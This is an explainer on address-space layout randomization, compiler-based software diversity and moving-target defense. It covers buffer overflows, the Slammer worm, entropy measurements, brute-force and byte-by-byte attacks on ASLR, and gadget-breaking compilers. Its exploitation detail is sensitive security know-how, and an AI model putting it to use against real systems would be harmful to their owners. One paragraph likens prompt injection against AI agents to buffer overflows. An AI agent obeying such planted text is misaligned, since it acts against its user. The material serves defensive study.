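# Address-space layout randomization and software diversity as precedents for moving-target defense

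## Why does an attacker need to know where things are in memory?

Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) is a security technique in which an operating system loads a program's code, libraries, stack and heap at random addresses. It is the best-known kind of software diversity, which means producing versions of a program that do the same job but differ in details an attack depends on. Both are forms of moving-target defense, in which a defender varies a system over time or between copies so that an attacker's knowledge of it is incomplete or out of date. Engineers built these defenses against memory-corruption bugs, which let input overwrite or read memory the programmer never meant to expose. Researchers have since tried the same idea on software built around language models by randomizing the prompt format, the choice of model or the model's behavior.

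The older defenses rely on the fact that someone attacking a program's memory usually has to supply an address, and that a wrong address tends to crash the program instead of giving the attacker control of it.

### How excess input takes over a program

A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory, where every byte has a number called its address. These addresses are virtual, meaning that the operating system gives each running program a private range of numbers and the processor translates them into locations in the physical chips. Two programs can therefore both use address 5,000 without touching the same byte. Because no other program's data can be in the way, the system can lay a program out identically every time it starts, on every machine that runs it. Before randomization, systems largely did this. On Windows, for example, each library (a file of routines that many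 programs share) had a preferred address, and the system loaded it there unless something else already occupied the spot.

Programs keep long-lived data in a region called the heap. Another region, the stack, matters more for the classic attack. It keeps track of calls between functions, which are units of code. Each call adds a block of memory called a stack frame, which holds the called function's local variables and its return address, the location of the instruction where the program should resume when the function ends.

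A buffer overflow occurs when a function copies more input into a fixed-size area of memory, called a buffer, than the buffer can hold. The C language does not check the length. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) used a real case in lpr, the Linux program that sends files to a printer. The program ran with the privileges of root, the administrator's account, and one of its functions copied a command-line argument into a fixed-size buffer on the stack. If an attacker supplied an argument that was far too long, the copy overwrote neighboring memory, including the return address, which tells the processor where to jump when the function finishes. The attacker chose the new address to point to instructions placed in the argument itself, and those instructions opened a command shell with root's privileges.

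Forrest and colleagues observed that such an exploit is brittle because its author must know in advance both the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address and the exact location of the code to run. Suppose that on a 32-bit machine the return address begins 1,012 bytes after the start of the buffer. Bytes 1,013 to 1,016 of the input then become the new return address. If the distance is actually 1,020, those four bytes overwrite something else, and the jump goes to the wrong place or never happens. If the distance is right but the code is elsewhere, the processor executes whatever is at the wrong address, and the program most likely crashes.

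### Why attackers turned to code reuse

An obvious repair is to stop the processor from running input as code. Operating systems divide memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and set permissions on each one. Under W^X ("write xor execute"), also called Data Execution Prevention or DEP, a page may be writable or executable but never both. Input can only arrive in writable pages, so a jump into it ends the program. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, describe how PaX, a patch for the Linux kernel, enforced this rule even on older processors that had no direct way to mark a page as non-executable. Newer processors do the check in hardware with very little overhead.

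W^X does not prevent the overflow itself. The stack has to be writable, so an attacker can still replace a return address, but the new address must lead to executable code that is already in memory. There is plenty of such code. Most Unix programs load the standard C library, which contains a routine that starts other programs. An attack that returns into this library (return-to-libc) can do much of what injected code could have done.

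Code-reuse attacks run pieces of a program's own code in an order the attacker chooses. In the most flexible form, the pieces are short instruction sequences called gadgets. A typical gadget ends in a return instruction, which takes the next address from the stack and jumps there. An attacker who has overwritten the stack with a list of gadget addresses can therefore make the processor run one gadget after another. One gadget might load a value, another add to it, and another store the result. In a large enough program, an attacker can usually find gadgets for any computation.

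This made exact addresses more valuable. An attacker who injected code could tolerate some error by putting a long run of do-nothing instructions before the payload, so that a jump to anywhere in the run would still reach it. Library routines and gadgets have no such padding, so each address has to be right, usually to the byte, and a chain of twenty gadgets needs twenty correct addresses. But as long as every machine had the same layout, the attacker could look up all twenty in advance on a private copy of the program.

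### One exploit for every copy

On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began spreading through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had already released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Its traffic led to canceled flights and cash machine failures. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), the journal version of the study, also reported failures of data-entry terminals at an emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Network operators began filtering the worm's traffic within the hour, but nearly every machine it could infect was already infected by then, so any defense that depended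 on people reacting would have come too late.

The entire Slammer worm fit into one 404-byte packet. It could be that simple because its author could write a fixed address into it. David Litchfield, who had discovered the flaw, explained the mechanism in *Preventing exploitation with rebasing* (2003), which he posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq nine days after the outbreak. According to Litchfield, every vulnerable server had the same instruction, which jumps to the top of the stack, at the same address in a library named sqlsort.dll. Slammer overwrote a return address with the address of that instruction, so the processor jumped to the stack and ran the worm's code there.

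If a server had loaded the library just 65,536 bytes higher, the Slammer worm could not have taken it over, although the server would still have had the bug and might have crashed. Litchfield therefore proposed that administrators "rebase" their libraries, which means changing the preferred address recorded in each file.

Huang (2003), in *dynamic and static code injection as well as population concept*, a reply on the same list, identified four conditions for Slammer's success: the overflow, the jump instruction at a known place, two pointers to system functions at predictable places in the same library, and a stack from which the processor would execute code. Removing any one of them would have stopped this worm. But the jump instruction's two bytes also occurred in several places in the main SQL Server program, so moving one library would not have stopped a worm rewritten to use those.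 Huang added that Microsoft's update appeared to close the overflow but leave the other three conditions in place for an attacker who found another bug.

Six years earlier, Forrest and colleagues had made the general case against what security researchers now call a software monoculture. They granted that identical copies behave consistently and are easier to debug, distribute and maintain. But a method for breaking into one computer works on all computers with the same configuration, so the danger grows with their number. They argued that if an intruder had to craft every attack for a particular machine, only sites with high-value information would be worth attacking, and those sites could use stronger protection. They traced the observation to 1989, when analysts noticed that only a few types of machine had been vulnerable to the Morris worm.

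A few different layouts would not have been enough. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm that could infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour. Dividing Slammer's victims among four layouts would have produced four populations of about that size, so an attacker who prepared four versions of the worm would have been delayed by less than an hour. To keep attackers from reusing the same attack on many machines, the layout has to differ on nearly every machine, which in practice means that software must vary it.

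### Where the remedy came from

Engineers had already used software diversity for reliability. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes N-version programming, a practice dating from the 1970s in which several teams independently write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and a vote decides the output. Paying several teams is expensive and yields only a few versions.

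In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* (1993), Frederick Cohen proposed automating the variation. He blamed the success of attacks largely on "the static nature of defense". The paper counts two programs as equivalent if identical sequences of inputs always produce identical sequences of outputs, even if the programs differ in speed or size. A tool can turn one program into many equivalents by swapping instructions for others with the same effect, reordering instructions, substituting variables, adding or removing jumps, or inserting code that does nothing. An attacker who defeats one version may not be able to reuse the attack on another, and each version may also be harder to analyze.

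Forrest and colleagues took up the idea in 1997. A programming language fixes some properties of a program and leaves others, such as the spacing of data on the stack, to whoever builds the compiler. They argued that the builder should randomize these arbitrary properties instead of picking one value for everyone. They preferred to make the changes late, because changing a program as it loads takes less effort than changing it during compilation, and far less than having developers write several versions. The random details then act as automatically generated secrets that an attack needs but correct code never uses.

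Forrest and colleagues tested one such change by modifying the compiler gcc to add between 8 and 64 bytes, in steps of 8, to any request for more than 16 bytes on the stack. The published attack on lpr then failed, because the return address was no longer at the position the exploit was written for. The difference in running time was negligible for the two programs they measured, and the extra stack space was roughly 10 to 15 percent. This is thin evidence of security, because they tried only one existing exploit and nobody adjusted it to the defense. For a function with a single large buffer, the scheme leaves only eight possible distances, few enough for an attacker to try in turn. It also did not hide the original copy of the argument, which held the attacker's instructions and which Linux stored in a predictable place. The researchers pointed this out and suggested randomizing that location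 next. They did not expect randomizing memory layout to help against other kinds of flaw, such as configuration mistakes.

By the time of Slammer, the idea was familiar enough that others on Bugtraq treated Litchfield's proposal as nothing new. In *Preventing exploitation with rebasing*, Zalewski (2003) replied that PaX already randomized the addresses of the stack and the main program on Linux, and Cohen (2003) pointed readers to the program-evolution paper.

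The name "moving-target defense" gained official standing in the United States at the end of that decade. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on networking and computing, asked for ideas that could change the balance between attackers and defenders. It received some 238 responses, sorted the ideas into five categories and held a summit on them in August 2009. One category was moving-target defense, with the slogan "attacks only work once if at all". NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* argues that an exploit is worth investing in heavily because targets look the same for a long time. If the targets keep changing, attackers must repeat their reconnaissance for every break-in and can no longer spread that investment over many attacks. The examples included randomizing compilers, dynamic address spaces and randomized network identities.

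The White House then listed moving targets among the first three "game-changing" concepts to come out of the exercise, and a federal research plan of 2011 made them a research thrust, according to SoS Newsletter's *Moving Target Defense (2014 Year in Review)*. The slogan was very ambitious. NIST's glossary entry *moving target defense* is less demanding and describes changes that increase an attacker's uncertainty, shorten the window of opportunity and increase the effort needed to probe and attack.

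### Across copies, over time, side by side

Moving-target defenses hinder an attacker in different ways. According to Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016), randomizing a system's components makes an attack less likely to succeed, changing a system as it runs shortens the useful life of an attack, and diversifying a collection of identical systems limits the damage.

Variation across a population means each machine has its own version, which defends against attacks like Slammer. It protects the population better than it protects any single machine, since an attacker who targets only one machine and can study it needs only that machine's version.

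Variation over time means that one copy keeps changing. What the attacker has learned becomes outdated at the next change, so the change helps only if it comes before the attacker can use that knowledge. Making a new random choice while the system is in use is called re-randomization.

In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed running several versions of a program side by side on the same input while a monitor checks for any divergence. The attacker then has to compromise every version with the same input.

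A defender can also vary an AI agent in all of these ways. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by reading email and sending replies. Its counterpart to the buffer overflow is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the agent's input that makes it act against its user's or developer's intent. As with the overlong argument to lpr, input that should have been only data ends up directing the system. Researchers usually measure defenses by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

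## How does ASLR work, and how many guesses does it take to break?

PaX, the Linux patch that enforced W^X, also contained the first full design for ASLR. Its pseudonymous author, pipacs, coined the name in July 2001, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *ASLR*, a short history of the technique. When a program starts under PaX, the kernel (the core of the operating system) draws three random numbers and shifts a different part of the program's memory by each one. An attacker has to guess these numbers or find a way to learn them. How hard they are to guess depends on their entropy, measured in bits. A number with N bits of entropy has 2^N equally likely values, so each extra bit doubles the possibilities.

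### Three random offsets

PaX divides a program's memory into three areas: the main program's code and data, along with the heap that directly follows them; whatever the program maps into memory as it runs, including shared libraries and the stacks of additional threads; and the main stack. PaX shifts each area by its own random offset, but the distances within an area stay the same. If one routine in the C library begins 200,000 bytes after another, it will do so in every run, so an attacker who finds either address can calculate the other.

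Because the offsets are independent, an attack that needs addresses from two areas must guess the random bits of both at once. On 32-bit Intel processors, PaX randomizes 24 bits of the stack's address and 16 bits each for the libraries and the main program, so an attack that needs both a stack address and a library address must guess 40 bits.

PaX randomizes only 16 bits of a library's 32-bit address, mainly because of page alignment. The kernel can move a library only by whole pages of 4,096 (2^12) bytes, so the last 12 bits of an address, which give the position within the page, never change. PaX also doesn't randomize the top four bits, because varying them would break up the free space and leave no gap large enough for programs that need to map big blocks of memory. The remaining 16 bits give 65,536 possible positions. The stack's address has more random bits because the stack can start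 partway through a page.

How often a system randomizes addresses matters as much as how many addresses it can choose from. PaX picks new offsets each time a Linux program starts through the execve system call. But a running program can also copy itself with fork, and the copy keeps the same layout. Many network servers start once and then fork a worker process for each connection. If a worker crashes, the parent process forks another with exactly the same addresses. Some operating systems choose the addresses of shared libraries only once per boot.

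PaX does not move a program that is already running. Its documentation calls this infeasible, because compiled programs no longer contain all the information needed to find and correct every stored address.

### Adoption

OpenBSD, a Unix-like system whose developers emphasize security, began shifting the stack by a random amount in August 2001. Artur Grabowski, who made the change, wrote that it gave no "real security" but made attacks harder for unskilled attackers and added very little overhead. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, OpenBSD randomized libraries from November 2003, and Linux turned on randomization of the stack and libraries by default in 2005. Linux began randomizing the heap in 2008 and added support for moving the main program.

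Microsoft introduced ASLR with Windows Vista. Apple began with system libraries in 2007 and extended ASLR to the rest of a program's memory in 2011, according to *ASLR*, a chapter of University of Wisconsin course notes. FreeBSD did not turn it on by default until 2023. Some specialized systems still lack it. Wollman and Hastings added ASLR to OSv, a minimal operating system that runs a single application in the cloud, in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (2026). Until then, every copy of OSv had nearly the same memory layout.

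### How random are real systems?

A 64-bit processor has far more room for randomization. Current desktop systems let an ordinary program use 47 bits of address. Page alignment fixes 12 of them, which leaves at most 35 bits to randomize, or 33 on Apple's own processors, whose pages are four times as large. No major desktop system randomizes all the available bits.

Binosi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, measured how random the addresses are in practice. They wrote a test program that recorded the addresses of about 60 objects in its own memory, and ran it millions of times on each system. Because macOS and Windows choose some addresses only at boot, the researchers also restarted those systems thousands of times. The table gives their estimates in bits of entropy. The system chooses new addresses each time the program starts, except where the table says "at boot".

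| System | Main program | Libraries | Main stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| Linux 6.4 | 28.8 | 28.9, but 19.0 for large libraries | 30.8 |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 (at boot) | 19.0 (at boot) | 28.2 |
| macOS 13.4 on an M1 processor | 11.6 | 15.6 (at boot) | 12.0 |

Windows randomizes the stack well but does much worse with the main program and libraries, where code-reuse attacks find their gadgets. No macOS entry in the table reaches the 16 bits of randomness that PaX provided on 32-bit machines in 2001.

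The fall from 28.8 to 19.0 bits on Linux was a side effect of a performance improvement. Since version 5.18, the kernel has handled memory in larger blocks where it can, and it places any library of 2 megabytes or more on a 2-megabyte boundary. That fixes the last 21 bits of the library's address instead of the last 12. The standard C library, the one attackers want most, is now large enough to be affected. zolutal's *ASLRn't* reported the same loss on several widely used file systems and found that large 32-bit libraries were no longer randomized at all. A fix followed in 2024, but according to a July message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024), it seemed to help only 32-bit programs running on 64-bit kernels.

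More address bits don't guarantee more randomness. In an older comparison, Ganz and Peisert (*ASLR*, 2017) counted 15 changing bits on 64-bit OpenBSD and 20 on 32-bit Debian Linux. Such counts can overstate the protection because the possible addresses may not be equally likely. Binosi and colleagues found that Windows places many heap objects near the middle of their range more often than near the ends, so an attacker has better odds guessing there first.

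### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose an attacker must guess N random bits, and each wrong guess crashes the program, which then restarts. The number of guesses needed depends on whether the program restarts with the same layout.

If the layout stays the same, the attacker can work through the possibilities without repeating any. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so the average number of tries is (2^N + 1)/2, or about 2^(N-1). If the system picks a new random layout after every try, earlier failures rule nothing out, so each guess has a 1 in 2^N chance and the average is 2^N tries.

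Redrawing the layout therefore only doubles the attacker's average work, the same as adding one bit of entropy. Redrawing it more than once per try gives no further protection against guessing, but it can help if a leak has revealed part of the layout. The next table shows the average time needed to guess the layout at 100 tries a second.

| Bits to guess | Same layout throughout | New layout after every try |
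|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 16 | 5.5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 19 | 44 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 28 | 15.5 days | 31 days |
| 40 | 174 years | 348 years |

Against a fixed layout, an attacker is certain to succeed within 2^N tries. PaX's documentation gives the chance of success within x tries as x/2^N for a fixed layout and 1 - (1 - 2^-N)^x for one that changes after each try. By the second formula, an attacker has only a 63 percent chance of success within 2^N tries and needs about three times as many for a 95 percent chance. For an attacker who can make only a few tries, the two formulas give almost the same small chance.

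The formula for changing layouts also applies to an attacker who attacks many machines once each, since every machine has its own layout. With 16 bits of entropy, a worm that guessed once on each of the 75,000 machines Slammer infected would take over about one of them on average.

Binosi and colleagues measured how many tries it took to exploit a real flaw in sudo, the Unix program that lets permitted users run commands as administrator. On their Linux system, the C library's address had 19 bits of entropy and changed at every start, so the expected number of tries was 2^19, or 524,288. The average over 500 successful runs was 555,765. At 283 tries a second, an attack took about 33 minutes. With eight copies running at once, the first success came after about four minutes. The attack was local, so the attacker could already run programs on the machine and restart sudo at will.

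N is the number of bits the attack must guess, which can be much smaller than the number the system randomizes. PaX's documentation notes that an attacker may be able to fill memory with many copies of the same data, so that a rough guess will hit one of them. Binosi and colleagues describe a 2023 flaw in the Linux program loader that let attackers do this with up to 6 megabytes of text. They put the chance of success at about 1 in 4,096 per try, so an attack making 300 tries a second would take about 14 seconds.

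Page alignment keeps the last 12 bits of a code address fixed, so an attacker who can overwrite just the last byte of an existing pointer can sometimes redirect it to nearby code without guessing. Overwriting the last two bytes changes 16 bits, of which only four are random, so one try in 16 succeeds.

### Sixteen bits in 216 seconds

Shacham, Page and colleagues tested PaX on what was then ordinary hardware in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004). They attacked the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux, with both ASLR and W^X switched on. That version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle extension for Apache.

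A conventional attack of this kind would have had to guess both stack and library addresses, 40 bits in all. Shacham and colleagues avoided guessing stack addresses by using a pointer to the attacker's data that the program had already left on the stack. They then had to guess only the library offset, which had 16 bits.

The attacker found the offset by trying to make the server call a harmless library routine that pauses. A wrong guess crashed the worker process and closed the connection immediately. Apache then forked a new worker with the same layout, and the attacker tried the next value. A correct guess made the connection hang for about 16 seconds. The attacker then knew the offset and therefore the address of every routine in the library, including one that runs commands. One more request gave the attacker control.

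Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds. The expected number of tries was 32,768, or roughly 150 a second. Each try used about 200 bytes of network traffic, so a typical attack sent 6.4 megabytes. Ten trials is a small sample, but the result agrees well with the arithmetic. The method does not depend on any feature specific to Apache. If the server had restarted with a new layout after every crash, the attack would have taken about twice as long.

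Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines, the only benefit of this kind of randomization was slowing worms slightly. Randomizing all 20 bits that page alignment allows would have made the attack take only 16 times as long, or a little under an hour. They considered the move to 64-bit processors the most promising solution. They expected these machines to have at least 40 random bits, and thought an attacker could hardly make enough guesses to find them over a network without being noticed.

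The prediction about the hardware was right, but operating systems have not used all the available space. Linux randomizes 28 or 29 bits, which is less than 40 but still enough to make plain guessing slow. Its large libraries keep only 19 random bits, a Windows program has 17, and a macOS program has 12. Plain guessing is not slow against any of these if the program restarts quickly after each crash.

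### Slowing the attacker down

All of these times assume that the target keeps restarting and nobody reacts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so an attack that needs thousands of guesses is easy to notice. PaX's documentation had recommended combining ASLR with a mechanism that detects crashes and responds to them, although PaX did not include one. A defender has little control over how many bits an attack must guess, but can limit how many guesses the attacker gets.

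Shacham and colleagues did not think alerts or automatic shutdowns would stop the attack. An administrator who received an alert would have less than four minutes to understand the problem and respond. If the system shut the server down automatically, anyone who could crash it could take the site offline, and they cited an estimate that an hour offline cost Amazon about $180,000. Administrators also cannot easily tell a dangerous flaw from one that merely causes crashes. In 2002, Apache's own developers believed for several days that attackers could not exploit a flaw on 32-bit systems, until someone published a working exploit.

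Attackers can get around softer responses too. If the system reacts only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine attempts a minute. If it blocks the source of the bad requests, the attacker can spread them over a network of hijacked computers. Some of these networks already had hundreds of thousands of computers in 2004.

These gaps are less serious when there is more entropy. At nine tries a minute, guessing 16 bits takes two and a half days on average, which a patient attacker might accept, while guessing 28 bits takes about 28 years. An attacker with 200,000 hijacked computers could guess 16 bits without using any of them twice, but would need about 670 tries from each to guess 28 bits. Rate limits that are too weak to protect a 32-bit program can therefore be effective for a well-randomized 64-bit one. The objection about taking sites offline applies to both kinds of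 program.

Apple has since applied the idea to iMessage. Groß (2020), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, had shown that an attacker with a memory-corruption bug could remotely work out the address of an iPhone's shared libraries in a couple of minutes. The attack repeatedly crashed a service and checked whether the phone still sent delivery receipts. According to Groß (2021), iOS 14 waits exponentially longer before each restart of the crashing service. If it detects signs of this attack, it also gives the service a new library address at the next start. Groß estimates that an exploit depending on repeated crashes would now need between several hours and half a day (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021). Delaying restarts suits a phone's messaging service because it inconveniences only one user.

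Servers have to be selective about whom they penalize for crashes. Since version 9.8, OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote Unix machines, has by default penalized network addresses whose behavior crashes the server. This leaves other users unaffected, but an attacker with many computers can get around this kind of defense.

A limit on connections can delay an attack more than ASLR does. In an advisory on Openwall (2024), the security company Qualys described an attack on a flaw in OpenSSH that had to win a race against a timer, which took about 10,000 tries. The server accepted only 100 connections every two minutes, so winning the race took three to four hours. ASLR added only one bit of randomness on that 32-bit system. Qualys could guess the C library's address correctly half the time, so ASLR doubled the time to between six and eight hours.

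### Guessing one byte at a time

The formulas above assume that an attacker must guess the whole address at once. An attacker who can test part of an address needs far fewer tries, just as a combination lock is quicker to open if each wheel clicks at the right digit. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay et al., 2014) showed that many servers allow this.

An attacker can guess a secret value one byte at a time if the server forks its workers, because each replacement worker has the same layout. The attacker sends an input one byte too long for the buffer, and the extra byte overwrites the first byte of whatever secret value comes next on the stack. A wrong guess normally crashes the worker and closes the connection, while a correct guess leaves the value unchanged and the worker keeps running. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker finds the right one after about 128 tries on average, then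 keeps it and moves on to the next byte.

Guessing eight bytes one at a time takes about 8 × 128 = 1,024 tries, while guessing all 64 bits at once would take 2^63 on average. Attackers had already used this method against stack canaries, secret values that a compiler places in front of each return address. The program checks the canary before a function returns and stops if an overflow has changed it. Bittau and colleagues extended the method to the return address beyond the canary, and so used it against ASLR. On 64-bit Linux, three of the return address's eight bytes are predictable. Guessing the other five one at a time takes about 640 tries, while guessing their 28 random bits together would take 2^27, or about 134 million.

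The attack can succeed even when the attacker has never seen the program. Once the attacker knows roughly where the code is, they send requests that each point the return address at a different place in it. Most requests crash the worker, but some make it hang or carry on. By varying what comes next on the stack, the attacker can work out from these reactions what the instructions at each place do. After finding enough gadgets, the attacker can make the server send the program's code over the network, and then build the rest of the attack by ordinary means.

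Bittau and colleagues automated the whole process and tried it on three servers:

- The nginx web server fell after 2,401 requests, in about one minute. Reading the stack took 846 of those requests.
- A small server that a colleague had written, and whose code they had not seen, took 1,950 requests and five minutes.
- The MySQL database, with a vulnerable encryption library, took 3,851 requests and 20 minutes, partly because it was slow to restart.

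MySQL started afresh after each crash, so its random addresses changed and reading them byte by byte would not have worked. But its main program always loaded at the same address because, as was usual on Linux at the time, it had not been compiled to be movable. The flaw also let the attacker skip the canary. According to Bittau and colleagues, the attack would have failed if the main program had been movable.

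The technique also requires a stack buffer overflow and precise control over the last byte overwritten. The attacker's requests must keep reaching the same machine, so a load balancer can defeat the attack by spreading connections over many servers with different layouts.

Delaying restarts helps less here than against ordinary guessing, because the attack needs few tries. Bittau and colleagues considered a Linux security patch that delays the restart by 30 seconds after a crash. A version of their attack tailored to nginx needed about 1,000 requests, so it would still finish in around eight hours. At a small site, it might go unnoticed overnight.

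One recommended defense is to redraw both the layout and the canary after every crash. This only doubles the work for an attacker who guesses whole addresses, but one who guesses byte by byte loses all the bytes found so far whenever a guess fails. That attacker must therefore guess all 28 bits together, which raises the average from 640 tries to 2^28, or about 268 million. For this to work, a server has to start each replacement worker as a new program instead of forking it from the old one. All of the program's code must also move, including shared libraries, which Windows and macOS leave in place until the next reboot.

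## How do compilers make each copy of a program different?

ASLR moves a whole library by one offset, so an attacker who finds one routine in it can calculate where all the others are. To prevent this, researchers have also varied the code within programs, so that two copies differ in their instructions and in the order and spacing of those instructions.

### Random choices in the compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. There are usually many correct translations, and an ordinary compiler picks the one it estimates to be fastest or smallest. A diversifying compiler makes some of these choices at random. Its random number generator starts from a number called a seed. A new seed gives a new variant, and the same seed always gives the same variant again. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), in *SoK*, surveyed two decades of such schemes. The main changes, several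 of which Cohen had already proposed in 1993, are:

- Inserting instructions that do nothing, known as NOPs (for "no operation"). This is always possible, and it moves all the code that follows.
- Swapping instructions for equivalent ones. To add y to x, for example, a program can negate y and subtract it.
- Reordering instructions that do not depend on each other's results.
- Reassigning registers, the small storage slots in the processor that hold the values in use. The program rarely cares which register holds a value, but an attacker may need a gadget that loads a particular one.
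- Shuffling basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jump except at the end. The compiler adds jumps so that the blocks still run in the right sequence.
- Shuffling whole functions, which has almost no effect on speed.
- Varying stack frames. Besides adding padding, as Forrest and colleagues did, the compiler can reorder local variables or put each frame at a random place instead of next to its caller's.

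Shuffling functions alone can put a library of 1,000 functions in about 2^8,530 different orders. But an attack that takes all its gadgets from one function needs only that function's position. If functions in a 2-megabyte library start at multiples of 16 bytes, that function has at most 131,072 possible positions, or 17 bits of entropy. The gain over ASLR comes when an attack needs gadgets from several functions, because finding one function no longer reveals the positions of the others.

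### How a gadget disappears

The table shows six bytes of Intel machine code in hexadecimal, before and after a compiler inserts a NOP (the byte 90). The first four bytes come from an example in Stewart (2018), *Algorithmic Diversity for Software Security*.

| Address | 1000 | 1001 | 1002 | 1003 | 1004 | 1005 | 1006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 11 | 01 | c3 | 58 | c3 | |
| With a NOP | 89 | 11 | 90 | 01 | c3 | 58 | c3 |

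The original code has four instructions. The bytes 89 11 store a value in memory, 01 c3 adds two registers, 58 loads a value from the stack into the register EAX, and the final c3 returns. Intel instructions vary in length, and the processor starts reading wherever a jump lands. If an attacker makes it jump to address 1001, the second byte of the code, it reads 11 01 as an instruction that adds to a value in memory, and then c3 as a return. Together these form a usable gadget that the compiler produced by accident.

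With the NOP in place, a processor that jumps to 1001 decodes 11 90 as the start of a longer instruction, which uses the next four bytes as part of a memory address. Those four bytes include the return, so it no longer executes as an instruction and the gadget no longer works.

The original also has a gadget at 1004 that loads a value into EAX and returns. The NOP moves the gadget to 1005. An attack written for the original still jumps to 1004, which now holds only a return. The processor then uses the value meant for EAX as the next address to jump to, and the program most likely crashes.

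Reassigning registers can break a gadget without moving it. If the compiler had used ECX instead of EAX, the byte at 1004 would be 59, and the gadget would load the wrong register.

### How many gadgets survive?

Counting possible variants can overstate the protection, because two variants may differ and still be vulnerable to the same attack. For example, inserting a NOP near the end of a program leaves the gadgets before it unchanged. Larsen and colleagues therefore consider counting surviving gadgets, which have the same effect at the same address in different variants, a stricter test.

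Stewart built 25 variants of the SQLite database with each of several methods and counted the gadgets that each pair of variants had in common. The last column gives the average over the 300 pairs for each method.

| Method | Shared gadgets over all pairs | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random NOPs, 5% chance before each instruction | 3,706 | 12.4 |
| Random NOPs, 25% chance | 1,465 | 4.9 |
| Random NOPs, 50% chance | 621 | 2.1 |
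| Random NOPs, 75% chance | 732 | 2.4 |
| Random NOPs, 100% chance | 1,580 | 5.3 |
| Planned padding plus random NOPs | 311 | 1.0 |

Adding more NOPs helps only up to a point. When the chance of inserting a NOP before each instruction is well above one half, nearly every instruction has one before it, so the instructions' positions become predictable again.

The planned method does better because it builds each variant from the previous one, keeping its NOPs and adding at least 60 bytes of padding at the front. This makes it hard for a gadget to return to a position that an earlier variant used. But the padding grows with the number of copies, and the millionth variant would need about 60 megabytes of it. Padding at the front also shifts the whole program at once, so without the random NOPs the method would have the same weakness as ASLR.

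An average of two shared gadgets is very few for an attacker who needs a chain of twenty, but the odds improve if the attacker collects many variants and picks the gadgets that survive most often. At the 5 percent rate, 215 of Stewart's gadgets were at the same address in three variants.

NOPs also take time to execute. Larsen and colleagues' survey lists a compiler whose random NOPs slowed standard benchmark programs by 5 to 10 percent and the Apache web server by 11 percent. Most programs spend about 90 percent of their time in 10 percent of their code, so another compiler in the survey measured which parts ran most often and put fewer NOPs there. This cut the average slowdown to 1 percent.

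In *Constraint-Based Software Diversification for Efficient Mitigation of Code-Reuse Attacks*, Tsoupidi, Castañeda Lozano and Baudry (2020) present DivCon, a compiler that searches for program variants within a slowdown limit set by the user. They tried it on 17 functions, generating up to 200 variants of each. When they allowed no slowdown, the share of pairs of variants with no gadget in common ranged from zero to 94 percent, depending on the function. When they allowed up to a 10 percent slowdown, it ranged from 63 to 99 percent.

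The 10 percent limit applies to the compiler's estimate of speed, not to measured running time, and the functions had only 10 to 30 instructions each. Some code can't be varied much: in one function, every instruction depended on the others, so DivCon found just 26 variants within the limit.

All these counts apply only if the attacker cannot read the target's own copy of the code. Attackers later learned to read it while the program was running.

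### Where to do the randomizing

A vendor can randomize a program before distributing it, or the user's machine can randomize it afterward. The choice affects much more than speed. The slowdowns below come from the survey by Larsen and colleagues and exclude schemes that encode instructions.

| Who randomizes | Slowdown | Sharing libraries in memory | Signing | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, before distribution | 1–11% | Unaffected | Vendor must sign every copy | Every copy needs its own patch |
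| Installer | 0–21% | Unaffected | Breaks the vendor's signature | Every copy needs its own patch |
| Loader | 1–9% | Lost if the code itself changes | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Running program | 5–250% | Lost if the code itself changes | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The compiler can make the widest range of changes because it has the source code. But the vendor must produce a separate copy for every user and keep enough ready for downloads to start promptly. Much of the work is the same for every copy, and Larsen and colleagues cite a method that saves up to 92 percent of compilation time by storing the repeated parts.

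An installer can change old programs whose source code nobody has. It must first recover the instructions from the finished file, where code and data are mixed, and no method can do this correctly for every program. If the installer mistakes data for code, it may break the program, so many schemes add checks that run alongside the program and slow it down. The rewritten file also no longer matches the vendor's digital signature, which operating systems and app stores use to confirm where a program came from.

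A loader avoids the signature problem by changing only the copy in memory, after the system has checked the file, as ASLR does. But an operating system normally keeps one copy of a library in physical memory for all programs to share. If the loader shuffles the library's code differently for each program, each program needs its own copy.

Some code exists only while a program runs. A browser, for instance, translates JavaScript into machine code as pages load, so that code can be varied only while the browser is running. One browser engine slowed down by 5 percent when it randomized its own output, and by 250 percent when an outside tool rewrote that output.

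Diversity can also make it harder for attackers to learn from patches. Attackers often compare a program before and after an update to find the bug it fixes, then attack users who have not installed the update. If the vendor randomizes each release, thousands of meaningless changes hide the real one. One such scheme in the survey slowed programs by 5 to 30 percent.

### Encoding instructions with a secret key

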